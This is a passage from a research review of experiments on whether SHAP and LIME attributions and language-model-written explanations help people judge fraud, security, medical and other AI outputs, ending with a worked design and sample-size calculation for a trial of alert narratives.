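| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
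| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

Attributions didn't reduce regret or improve accuracy, and decisions took an average of 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone. About 6 of those seconds came from a penalty rather than reading time. The average includes a 600-second penalty for every transaction an analyst passed on, and analysts passed on 3.2% with SHAP and 2.2% with the score alone.

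The analysts nevertheless felt better informed. They were "sure" of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score, and attributions added at least another 10 percentage points. They rated the placebos as poor information, and their confidence with them was about the same as with the score alone. Yet their decisions were no worse with the placebos than with real attributions, so people can evidently tell a real attribution from a useless one without making better decisions with it.

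Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and about 39% with real attributions. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so the fall could be chance. The order of the trial may also be the cause, since the placebos show a similar or larger fall. All the explanations came after the other two conditions, with SHAP first and the placebos last, and by then the analysts may have grown used to approving transactions.

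The trials by Jesus and colleagues and by Amarasinghe and colleagues largely agree on attributions. Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, which they say found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The trials differ on the effect of the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first trial and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

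In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for two things the charts didn't provide: information on how the highlighted features had related to past decisions, and a screen that brought the relevant data forward so they would have less to read.

### Attention moves, accuracy doesn't

As noted at the start of this report, Weerts and colleagues hypothesised that attributions expose silly reasons, point out overlooked features and shorten the list of things to consider. Their 2019 tests show most clearly how a chart affects a reviewer's reasoning.

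In the first test, 102 undergraduates judged whether positive predictions about people's incomes were correct. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's score and then with a SHAP chart as well. Accuracy was 59% without the chart and 61% with it. The published test statistic implies that the students changed about 136 of 978 answers after seeing the chart, 74 from wrong to right and 62 from right to wrong. They reported the same mental effort with and without the chart.

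Weerts and colleagues ran the only one of the four trials that tested whether the effect was small, rather than merely failing to find one. They could rule out a difference of more than five points in either direction. However, students who had just answered a question may have been reluctant to change their answer, which would hide some of the benefit.

A second test avoided the problem by showing each person some cases with charts and different cases without them. The 57 participants, mostly graduate and PhD students, judged predictions of school grades based on 13 features. The estimated odds ratio for a correct answer was 1.13, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.49 to 2.61, so the charts could have halved the odds or more than doubled them.

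The participants' written reasons support the idea that attributions draw attention to features people would otherwise overlook. For one pupil with a large attribution for absences, 2 of the 20 people who didn't see the chart mentioned absences, compared with 11 of the 29 who did. Attributions may also draw attention to features that hardly matter. In another case, 1 of 28 people mentioned paid maths classes without the chart and 4 of 16 did with it, although the attribution for those classes was only −0.01.

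Groups of students in the first test most often explained their decisions by citing the case's own features, followed by the model's score. They mostly used attributions to adjust the score up or down. Weerts and colleagues find this reliance on the score worrying, because raw scores often don't match the true probabilities. The reliance also helps explain the small effect, since a chart that divides up a score adds little for someone who has already decided how far to trust the score.

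### An illusion of understanding

After seeing a chart, people may think they understand the model better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. They first showed it with everyday things such as bicycles, which most people believe they understand until they have to explain them.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in people reading SHAP values. Forty participants worked with a moderator and 107 worked alone online, and most had little practical knowledge of AI. They saw a table of 16 loan applications, each with a predicted risk of default. Red or blue shading showed how far each entry had raised or lowered the risk, and participants could load more applications or invent their own.

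Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points. They wrote down how it worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for new applicants, and then saw how many they had got right.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the attributions | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
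| Answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The attributions made the online group feel that they understood more, but they averaged only 2.66 correct answers out of eight. The moderated group averaged 2.85, and guessing would average 1.86. After seeing their results, 72% of the online group and 63% of the moderated group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the attributions.

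It's less clear that the attributions caused the illusion. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any attributions and at 3.64 by the end, so they had been overconfident from the start. Nobody took the test without attributions, so we can't tell whether the shading helped people predict the model at all. The questions were also about the model's behaviour in general, while each SHAP value explains a single prediction. Chromik and colleagues saw people struggle to generalise from single predictions to the whole model. One participant missed that another feature, such as gender, also played a part, and so concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, which they found illogical.

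When alert reviewers are surveyed about attribution charts, the timing of the survey can affect the result. Ratings collected straight after people first saw the charts would have shown an improvement. The moderated group lowered their ratings after having to write an explanation, but the online group, who spent less time writing, lowered theirs only after seeing their results.

### Inside a security operations centre

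There is little controlled evidence from security teams, the obvious users of explained alerts. *Towards XAI in the SOC* (Eriksson and Grov, 2022) describes a five-month experiment with SHAP and LIME at a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's networks for attacks. The researchers interviewed ten of the centre's staff, who compared an alert from a hand-written rule with one from a neural network. The neural network's alert came with no attributions, with LIME or with SHAP. The attributions were a table of the top three features, with some text on how to interpret them. The researchers didn't measure accuracy or time.

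The staff found neither kind of alert faster to analyse, and thought the neural network's alerts demanded more skill. One of them said the attributions pointed to features "I never would have thought of checking", which could speed up the work. Weerts and colleagues measured the same shift of attention. But a feature that no analyst would have checked can be either a discovery or a sign of a flaw in the model. One of the top three features in the SHAP example was a time-to-live value of 254. The sending machine sets a packet's starting value and each router subtracts 1, so the 254 may reflect the machines that generated the test data more than the attack.

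Eriksson and Grov had expected analysts to want as little detail about the model as possible, but many wanted more than SHAP and LIME provide, including how the model worked overall. A rule-based alert comes with the rule that triggered it, which an analyst can read and change, but a list of three attributions doesn't give them that kind of control.

Results were more encouraging for ContextBuddy, an assistant that learns from past investigations which parts of an alert's data are worth looking at. In a test by Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (*ContextBuddy*, 2025), 13 non-experts classified intrusion alerts 21.1% more accurately and 24% faster with the assistant. It used SHAP values to present evidence for and against each type of attack, without recommending an answer. But it also chose which data to show, so the gains may have little to do with SHAP. The fraud analysts had asked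 for something similar, a screen that highlights the relevant data.

### How much a null result rules out

A result that isn't significant can hide a real effect, and the confidence intervals in the 2026 trial are wide. The version of SHAP that uses background cases had an odds ratio of 0.76 for accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.53 to 1.09. For a reviewer who is right 70% of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to being right 55% to 72% of the time with one. For the version with the best result, the range is 65% to 80%. A three-point rise in accuracy might well matter to a bank that reviews thousands of alerts a year, but reliably detecting a rise from 80% to 83% would take about 2,600 reviews in each condition, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues had.

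The choice of cases matters as much as their number. The retailer's system automatically approved transactions with a score below 500 out of 1,000 and declined those above 617, so the analysts mostly saw the ones in between. The model is least certain about these cases, and their attributions may be split between features that raise the score and features that lower it. The trials were also short and gave the analysts no feedback on their decisions. Someone who works with the same detector for a year could learn which attributions tend to go with false alarms.

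These trials also don't test whether attributions help people find flaws in a model, which is the use that made them famous. The reader who noticed "Posting" had found a flaw in the whole classifier, which a developer could then fix. A fraud model that has been in use for years probably has few flaws that obvious, and a reviewer who does find one can't fix it while reviewing alerts. Attributions could be worth computing for developers even if they don't help reviewers judge individual cases.

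*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes calculating, before a trial, how much an explanation could add to what people already know. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the calculation showed that most of the explanations could add almost nothing, and as predicted, those explanations didn't help. When people tried to spot deceptive texts, they did badly on their own, and highlighting the words with large LIME attributions made them reliably better. Highlighting random words also made them reliably better, which suggests that part of the benefit came from something other than the attributions.

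By that reasoning, charts could matter more for anomaly detectors than for fraud classifiers. A fraud score estimates something the reviewer wants to know, but a reconstruction error of 0.0252 means little without an explanation. A reviewer of anomaly alerts would also be less likely to notice if the chart showed a feature's contribution with the wrong sign.

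## What do people gain and lose when attributions are put into words?

Readers of a SHAP chart have to work out what each feature name means and why the feature might matter. Prose can explain both, which is why readers like it. Researchers have studied its appeal more than its effect on people's decisions. Most experiments on decisions used text that a language model wrote without attributions. That text resembles SHAP narratives but is based on different information, so the results apply to them only partly.

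### What readers prefer and what they understand

In *Can LLMs Explain AI?*, a Brazilian study of intrusion detection, Freitas, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) showed 38 people three kinds of explanation for a network traffic classifier. The first had only SHAP and LIME charts. The second added text that GPT-5 wrote from the SHAP and LIME output, and the third added text that GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, wrote from the same output. Participants could approve of more than one version but could choose only one favourite.

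| Number of people (of 38) | Charts only | GPT-5 text | GPT-OSS-20B text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found it easy to understand | 14 | 25 | 20 |
| Thought it suited non-technical readers | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Thought it suited technical readers | 21 | 19 | 23 |
| Preferred it overall | 3 | 22 | 13 |

All but three participants preferred a version with text. But they thought the charts and the text were about equally suitable for technical readers, and only six participants described their own knowledge of cybersecurity as advanced. These results measure preference and perceived ease. Nobody had to make a decision, and the classifier was right 99.8% of the time on this dataset, so the study couldn't show what happens when a readable text supports a wrong output.

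Freitas and colleagues also had the language models explain the classifiers without SHAP or LIME, but left those explanations out of the user study because they were too inaccurate. The models were given 50 rows of data with the classifier's predictions and asked to identify the most important features. On average, GPT-5 identified two of the top three and GPT-OSS-20B identified one. The dataset shown to participants has only six features, so picking three at random would find 1.5 of the top three on average, which means GPT-OSS-20B did worse than chance. This is a good reason to supply attributions, but the test measured how faithful the explanations were to the classifier, not how useful they were to people.

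*Tell Me a Story!* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2025) also tested comprehension, using narratives written from SHAP values and from counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the case that would alter the prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. General readers found the SHAP narratives more convincing than the SHAP output alone in 93% of cases, and their objective understanding of the model's reasoning tended to improve greatly. But the narratives didn't change how often the readers' own decisions agreed with the model's.

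Better comprehension is the clearest benefit found so far for text based on attributions. The result for agreement is harder to interpret, because readers who accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones can make better decisions while agreeing with the model just as often as before. The 93% figure also has a drawback, since a text that convinces people does harm when the model is wrong.

Zeng and Zhu left a user study for later, so they add no evidence from readers.

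People did make better decisions in *LLM4Trust* (2026), a small study of another task. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party could trust another, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanation. With the explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The explanations were for the language model's own answers and involved no attributions. They may also have revealed those answers, in which case the volunteers could have gained by copying them. The reported averages don't show what happened when the model was wrong.

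### Talking to a language model about SHAP values

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study from Delft University of Technology, came closest to comparing attribution charts with a language model's account of them. Its 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one, they decided alone, saw the prediction of a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then change their answer.

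The participants were in five groups of about 61. One group saw only the prediction. Another could also explore a dashboard with a SHAP chart and four other kinds of explanation, such as the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Two groups got the same explanations from a chatbot with fixed replies. For one of these two groups, the replies also mentioned the features the participant had named as important. The last group could ask GPT-4 questions in their own words, and it ran the same explanation methods and described the results.

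The two middle columns below cover only the cases where a participant at first disagreed with the model.

| Explanation | Model right: switched to its answer | Model wrong: kept own answer | Final accuracy | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chatbot, fixed replies | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
| Chatbot, with the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
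| GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

All four kinds of explanation made people significantly more likely to abandon a correct answer when the model was wrong. Only the simpler chatbot made them significantly more likely to accept the model's correction when the model was right. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly, much as in the trials of charts alone.

People who used GPT-4 were significantly less likely than those who used the dashboard to keep a correct answer, and no more likely to accept a useful correction. Both groups switched to the model's answer in 57% of disagreements, so the GPT-4 group seems to have been worse at choosing when to switch. The evidence for this is thin, because each person saw only about three wrong predictions and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study.

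He and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group had a significantly worse objective understanding of the features than the other groups with explanations. That seems to contradict the gain in comprehension from SHAP narratives, but the measure is questionable. It compares the model's SHAP ranking with the three features that people named as reasons for their own decision, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

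The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, like the one Chromik and colleagues looked for in readers of SHAP values. This could explain why all the explanations increased reliance on the model. It explains GPT-4's poor result less convincingly, because the GPT-4 group reported slightly less trust in the system than the other three groups with explanations, though the difference was not significant.

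### Skin lesions, laypeople and physicians

A larger experiment separates right and wrong outputs more clearly, but its text didn't come from attributions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 623 people without medical training distinguish melanoma from harmless moles in photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary by the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, gives the same main figures.

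Each person judged 12 photographs with and without the diagnosis of an image classifier, which was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the diagnosis and the classifier's confidence. A second group also saw a heat map of the regions that had influenced the classifier, the image counterpart of a SHAP chart, and a third also saw similar photographs with the same diagnosis. A fourth group read an explanation by GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for whatever diagnosis the classifier had made.

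| Added to the diagnosis | Change in accuracy, classifier right | Change in accuracy, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the classifier was right also hurt more when it was wrong. Text explanations had the largest effect in both cases, and when the diagnosis was wrong, they did significantly more harm than the diagnosis alone. In one case, the classifier misclassified an irregular but benign mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, which is a warning sign for melanoma but also occurs in some harmless moles.

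On average, laypeople still gained most from the text (7.7 points, compared with 4.8 for the diagnosis alone), although the overall differences between explanations weren't significant. That ranking depends on how often the classifier is right. Compared with the diagnosis alone, text raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the classifier was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the classifier was wrong, so text would reduce accuracy overall if the classifier were right less than about 58% of the time. If people responded in the same way to a detector whose alerts are genuine one time in five, adding text would lower their accuracy by about four points. At the 89% that OCBC reports, it would raise accuracy by between three and four.

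Physicians reacted differently in a second experiment, in which 153 primary care physicians gave their three most likely diagnoses for photographs of various skin diseases. Suggestions from a different classifier raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points when shown alone and by 17.7 points when shown with a written explanation, but this difference could be due to chance. Wrong suggestions hardly affected their accuracy, with or without an explanation. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects physicians against misleading explanations.

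The conclusion is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't establish it. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice couldn't have lowered accuracy much even if every physician had followed it.

The researchers also counted how many participants were "deferential", meaning they got every case wrong that the classifier got wrong. Each physician saw only two or three such cases. By a rough calculation, about three in four physicians who ignored the classifier would still have been counted as deferential. A comparison with 320 medical students, who were deferential more often, has the same weakness, because people who know less will miss more of these cases whether or not they trust the classifier.

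The effect of order is somewhat better evidence about physicians. The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the suggestion and written explanation before making their own diagnosis than when they decided first. Both groups had the same training, so knowledge is less likely to explain this difference. Expertise may protect readers from deferring mainly when they have already formed their own opinion.

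With written explanations, physicians' confidence did track their accuracy much better (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without any AI). This could help someone reviewing a queue of alerts decide which cases to pass to a colleague, even if the reviewer's own verdicts were no more accurate.

A radiology study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) also found a gain in accuracy. It compared several ways for a language model to explain a suggested diagnosis to physicians. Physicians' diagnoses were 7.2% more accurate with step-by-step reasoning than with the suggestion alone (p = 0.040), and 9.7% more accurate than with a list of alternative diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the steps help physicians find and correct the model's errors. A physician can check each step against the case more easily than a general description that would fit many cases.

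### Neutral wording is persuasive enough

Marusich and colleagues predicted before their experiment that more persuasive explanations would mislead people more, and they were mostly wrong. They had GPT-4o predict whether people earned above a threshold and whether students would pass a course, and explain each of its own predictions in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations used no attributions.

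The 320 participants were in eight groups of 40, one for each combination of the two tasks and four conditions (the three styles and the prediction alone). Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. GPT-4o was right about 67% to 76% of the time, depending on the task and the style.

Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions, but reliance did. People followed GPT-4o's predictions significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none. The persuasive style had a similar but weaker effect, and reliance began to fall again with the extreme style, perhaps because readers noticed the exaggeration.

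In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, most clearly when they saw the prediction alone. When they also saw explanations, they accepted more wrong predictions, and this increase was as large as the increase for right predictions, sometimes larger. The researchers show this pattern only in a chart and don't test it, so it is only suggestive. It would explain how reliance could rise without any gain in accuracy, even though following GPT-4o was usually a good idea.

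Fewer people also did better than GPT-4o when the explanation was persuasive, though again the differences aren't significant. Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 beat GPT-4o when shown only the prediction, 25 with a neutral explanation, and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive styles.

The results are a reason for caution about narratives about alerts, because most are neutral in tone. Telling a language model to avoid exaggeration is sensible for other reasons, but it won't remove the effect on reliance if plain prose already has it. *Explaining Too Much?* describes a similar gap between trust and performance among 559 people who solved logic problems with a language model's help. Seeing a summary of the model's reasoning significantly raised people's trust, but they solved the problems no better than people who saw only the answers.

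### False trust and what the tables show

The results of another experiment are less damning than its abstract suggests. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them couldn't solve. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. None of the explanations used attributions.

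| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The resulting gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers is as large as the gap with the two-sided argument. The one-sided argument also raised acceptance of right answers far more than acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept more answers regardless of whether they are correct,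 and that only the two-sided argument helps people tell right from wrong.

False trust, defined in the study as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47%) among people who saw no explanation. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so the rise from 54.2% to 58.0% could easily be chance, and the differences between the gaps aren't firmly established either.

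The one-sided argument seems to have helped people more when they understood the problem better. It raised correct judgements from 47% to 61% among those who thought they might solve the problem given more time, but only from 47% to 51%, still no better than guessing, among those who had no idea how to solve it. Explanations appear to be most useful to people who can check part of them.

Readers' opinions of how helpful the text was were a poor guide to these benefits. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, the highest share for any version, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. People judged answers less accurately when they found the full reasoning helpful. In those cases they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they didn't find it helpful.

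### An explanation that few people followed

Fluent text doesn't always persuade people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. Participants read the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each song before answering. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI, which the researchers had arranged to be right half the time, and could change their answers.

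Half the participants also read explanations that the researchers call "bogus". For each song, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that it had influenced the prediction most, and ChatGPT wrote a plausible reason why. These explanations used no real attributions, but they have the same form as narratives that do, and they show what a faithful account of a meaningless attribution table would look like.

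| | No explanation | Bogus explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right | 11% | 11% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong | 9% | 7% |
| People who switched at least once | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |

Hardly anyone followed the AI, and the explanations made no significant difference. Yet people hadn't recognised the flaws in the explanations. Only 2 of the 23 who commented called them implausible, and nobody pointed out that some mentioned the singer's delivery, which the AI couldn't have known about because it had only the lyrics and a few facts about the song. Among the 31 people who completed a questionnaire, those who had read explanations reported slightly more trust in the AI, although their group had followed it no more often.

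The Eurovision participants may have switched so rarely because they had heard the music and knew that the AI had not. Like a fraud analyst who knows the customer, they had evidence of their own. This explanation seems better than the one Spillner and colleagues suggest, that people became attached to their first answers. Attachment can't be the whole reason, since the Delft participants also answered first and then switched in more than half of their disagreements with the model. With so little switching in either of its groups, the Eurovision study could hardly have detected a moderate effect of the text.

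### Fluency or less checking?

Xu and colleagues propose that written explanations persuade laypeople because they are easy to follow. Readers have to interpret a heat map and compare similar photographs for themselves, whereas a paragraph links a visible feature directly to a diagnosis. Readers may then take this ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

Another possibility is that readers check less. Someone who reads that the border of a mole is irregular may feel that the examination has already been done, and look less closely at the photograph. Xu and colleagues also describe a variant in which people do look, but see an ambiguous border as irregular because the text describes it that way.

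The effects of fluent wording and reduced checking are hard to separate, because both would lead people to accept more wrong outputs. But if fluency is responsible, length and a confident tone should matter a lot, and the quality of the content should matter little. If people check less, they should spend less time on the case itself or look up less of the underlying data.

There is some good evidence for an effect of fluency. Three dermatologists rated the explanations in the skin study for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, laypeople gained about 12 points more from text than from a heat map, and 9 more than from similar photographs. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a summary of the same study, people without medical training found explanations more convincing when they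 were vague or generic. Fluency is one possible reason, and another is that a vague text contains fewer claims that a reader could find to be false.

Length seems to have a similar effect. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimate the accuracy of language models' answers, especially when the explanations are longer. But longer explanations can also contain more reasons, so readers may be responding to content as well as length.

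In *Seeing the reasoning*, an online study of fact-checking, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied content and tone separately. Each of the 68 participants saw correct and incorrect reasoning, worded as certain, as uncertain or without any such cue. Trust and confidence in the decision rose with correct reasoning and with cues about certainty, so readers respond to both wording and substance. This fits the entrance-exam results, where explanations helped mainly with right answers, and the fall in reliance when GPT-4o's style became extreme.

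The evidence that people check less is weaker. Participants in the persuasion experiment took no less time to answer after reading an explanation, and those who read the extreme version took much longer. But timing began only once the whole text had appeared, so it excluded any checking they did while reading. At Delft, the GPT-4 group spent almost three times as long as the group without explanations and was the least likely to keep a correct answer. They must have spent much of that time on the conversation, and it isn't known how much they spent on the loan application.

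The Delft participants had also examined every application and decided on it before they saw the model's answer. They still gave up most of their correct answers when the model was wrong. Skipping the initial check can't explain that, though they may have been less willing to look at the application again. None of these studies reports whether people reopened the application or reread particular entries, which would have helped to settle the question.

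A reader's own knowledge probably matters whichever mechanism is at work. In Columbia DBMI's summary, Xu explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced people it may become part of the evidence. An analyst who recognises a large transfer as a nightly backup can reject an explanation that calls it malicious. An analyst without that knowledge may have no other interpretation, and the explanation will sound just as convincing when the alert is false.

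### From skin photographs to security alerts

Of the experiments that measured decisions on right and wrong outputs separately, only the Delft study used text based on SHAP values, and SHAP was one of five methods behind that text. The others are evidence about language-model explanations in general. Their findings on length, tone and the mere presence of prose should apply fairly well to SHAP narratives, because readers of an alert also see a fluent paragraph that connects a few features to a conclusion. Their findings on content apply less well, because most of the texts were arguments for an answer, while a faithful SHAP narrative describes how a model reached its output and includes the features that counted against it.

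How closely a narrative resembles the text in those experiments therefore depends on its prompt. OCBC's language model looks for red flags, so its narratives are closer to the one-sided arguments for exam answers than to a neutral list of contributions. If the prompt requires the narrative to include the negative sign on the six failed logins in the invented alert, the analyst has something to question.

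Security staff also differ from the participants. They have more expertise than the laypeople who judged skin lesions, but they work through long queues under time pressure. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 25 practitioners from 17 organisations described how they use language models in security operations centres and what worries them. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them.

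Most practitioners valued the models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat information, but a majority rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. False alarms have long been the usual complaint in these centres, but the practitioners now worried more about staff missing real attacks because they relied too much on a language model. This would happen if the model's text persuaded an analyst to close a genuine alert. Most of the experiments on false trust tested the opposite mistake, in which people accept a wrong answer that the text supports.

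These are opinions, and Thurner and colleagues prompted some of them by presenting overreliance as one of five risks to discuss. The interviews therefore can't show how often analysts miss attacks for this reason. The practitioners blamed human factors and their organisations' lack of preparation more than the models, and they still wanted to adopt the technology. Several said competition left them little choice.

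## How can one test and limit the harm an explanation does?

Measuring whether a language model's text causes security staff to miss attacks requires a trial in which reviewers judge comparable alerts with different amounts of explanation. Interviews can show that staff fear this effect, but not whether it occurs.

Every version of the alert has to include the detector's score, or the explanation will get credit for the score's effect. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier study of SHAP on these grounds. Its five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery better with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than from their own knowledge, but none of them worked with the predictions alone, so the study doesn't show whether the SHAP values helped.

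### Four versions of an alert

| Arm | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Score | Case data and the detector's score |
| Attributions | The same, plus the attribution table |
| Narrative | The same as the attributions arm, plus a narrative about this case |
| Placebo | The same as the attributions arm, plus a narrative about another case |

The effect of the attributions is the difference between the score arm and the attributions arm, and the effect of adding prose is the difference between the attributions arm and the narrative arm. If the placebo changes decisions as much as the real narrative does, reviewers are responding to the fluency of the text rather than its content.

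Lukassen and colleagues chose the placebo narratives for their LLM judges at random. Human reviewers may spot a random narrative too easily, and a reviewer who reads about a large transfer that isn't in the data may distrust every later text. A narrative from a case with a similar score and the same top features is harder to spot, although some of it will be true of the case under review.

Lukassen and colleagues deliberately left out a study arm with the narrative but no separate SHAP values. A narrative repeats those values in words, so that arm would mix the effect of the prose with the effect of the information. A company that plans to replace its charts with text still needs that arm, because its analysts will see only the narrative. It should also keep advice such as "you can reasonably trust the prediction" out of the narratives, or test it separately.

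### Why overall accuracy can mislead

A case is bad if the detector's output is wrong or rests on corrupted data, so that the reviewer should reject it. If one case in 20 were bad and reviewers behaved like the LLM judges in the electricity experiment, narratives would raise overall accuracy from 91.8% to 94.2%, but reviewers would accept 17 of every 20 bad cases instead of 14.

The share of outputs that people reject is no better as a summary, because it combines justified rejections with mistaken ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, people overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, but the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those trials. The richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. Researchers can detect this only by measuring rejection rates separately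 for right and wrong outputs, and they can also use those rates to calculate *d*′ and the threshold.

### How many bad cases a trial needs

Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the standard approximation for comparing two proportions. The number of independent judgements needed in each arm is

$$n=\frac{\left[z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

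Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of bad cases caught, and *p̄* is their average. For a fall from 30% to 15%, as in the electricity experiment, *p̄* is 0.225. The *z* values are 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The bracket is 1.157 + 0.489, or about 1.647. Its square divided by 0.15² is 120.5, so each arm needs 121 judgements of bad cases.

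If one alert in 20 is bad, each arm needs 2,420 natural alerts to include 121 bad cases, and the whole trial needs 9,680. Reviewing them would take about 160 hours at a minute per decision, which is roughly the fraud analysts' pace. OCBC, which has about 33 false alerts a month, would need nearly 15 months to collect enough of them.

The figure of 121 also assumes a large effect and a single comparison. Correcting for three planned comparisons raises it to 161. Detecting a difference between the effects of real and placebo narratives is likely to be much harder. If reviewers caught 15% of bad cases with one and 20% with the other, each arm would need 906 bad cases. A trial of the smaller size could show that narratives do harm, but probably not whether their content matters.

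### Adding bad cases without alerting the reviewers

Deliberately adding bad cases is a shortcut that can distort a test, because people behave differently when what they are looking for becomes common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of the 14 later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

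The second reading took place in a laboratory and affected no patient, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But people also miss more targets in laboratory searches when targets are rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

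A trial in which half the alerts are bad would therefore make reviewers unusually suspicious, and might understate the harm that narratives do in a real queue. A compromise is to raise the share of bad alerts from 5% to 10%. Each arm would then need 1,146 natural alerts, about 57 of them bad, plus 64 added bad cases. That halves the work and leaves plenty of correct outputs for the other half of the analysis.

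The added test cases also need a safeguard so that nobody blocks a real customer because of a test. At the hospital, a radiologist who tried to file a final abnormal report on an added case was then told that it was a test. The choice of bad cases also matters, because past alerts that investigators have cleared represent ordinary false alarms, while artificially corrupted inputs test a different and rarer failure.

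### When several people judge the same alert

It is tempting to save effort by showing each bad case to several reviewers. Their judgements aren't independent, because some cases fool nearly everyone. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect, by which one multiplies the sample size:

$$DE=1+\rho\,(m-1)$$

Here *m* is the number of judgements per case, and ρ measures how similar judgements of the same case are, from 0 (no more alike than judgements of different cases) to 1 (identical). With five reviewers per case and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so each arm needs 218 judgements instead of 121, covering 44 different bad cases. If the five reviewers always agreed, their judgements would give no more information than one reviewer's, and the trial would need 121 different bad cases.

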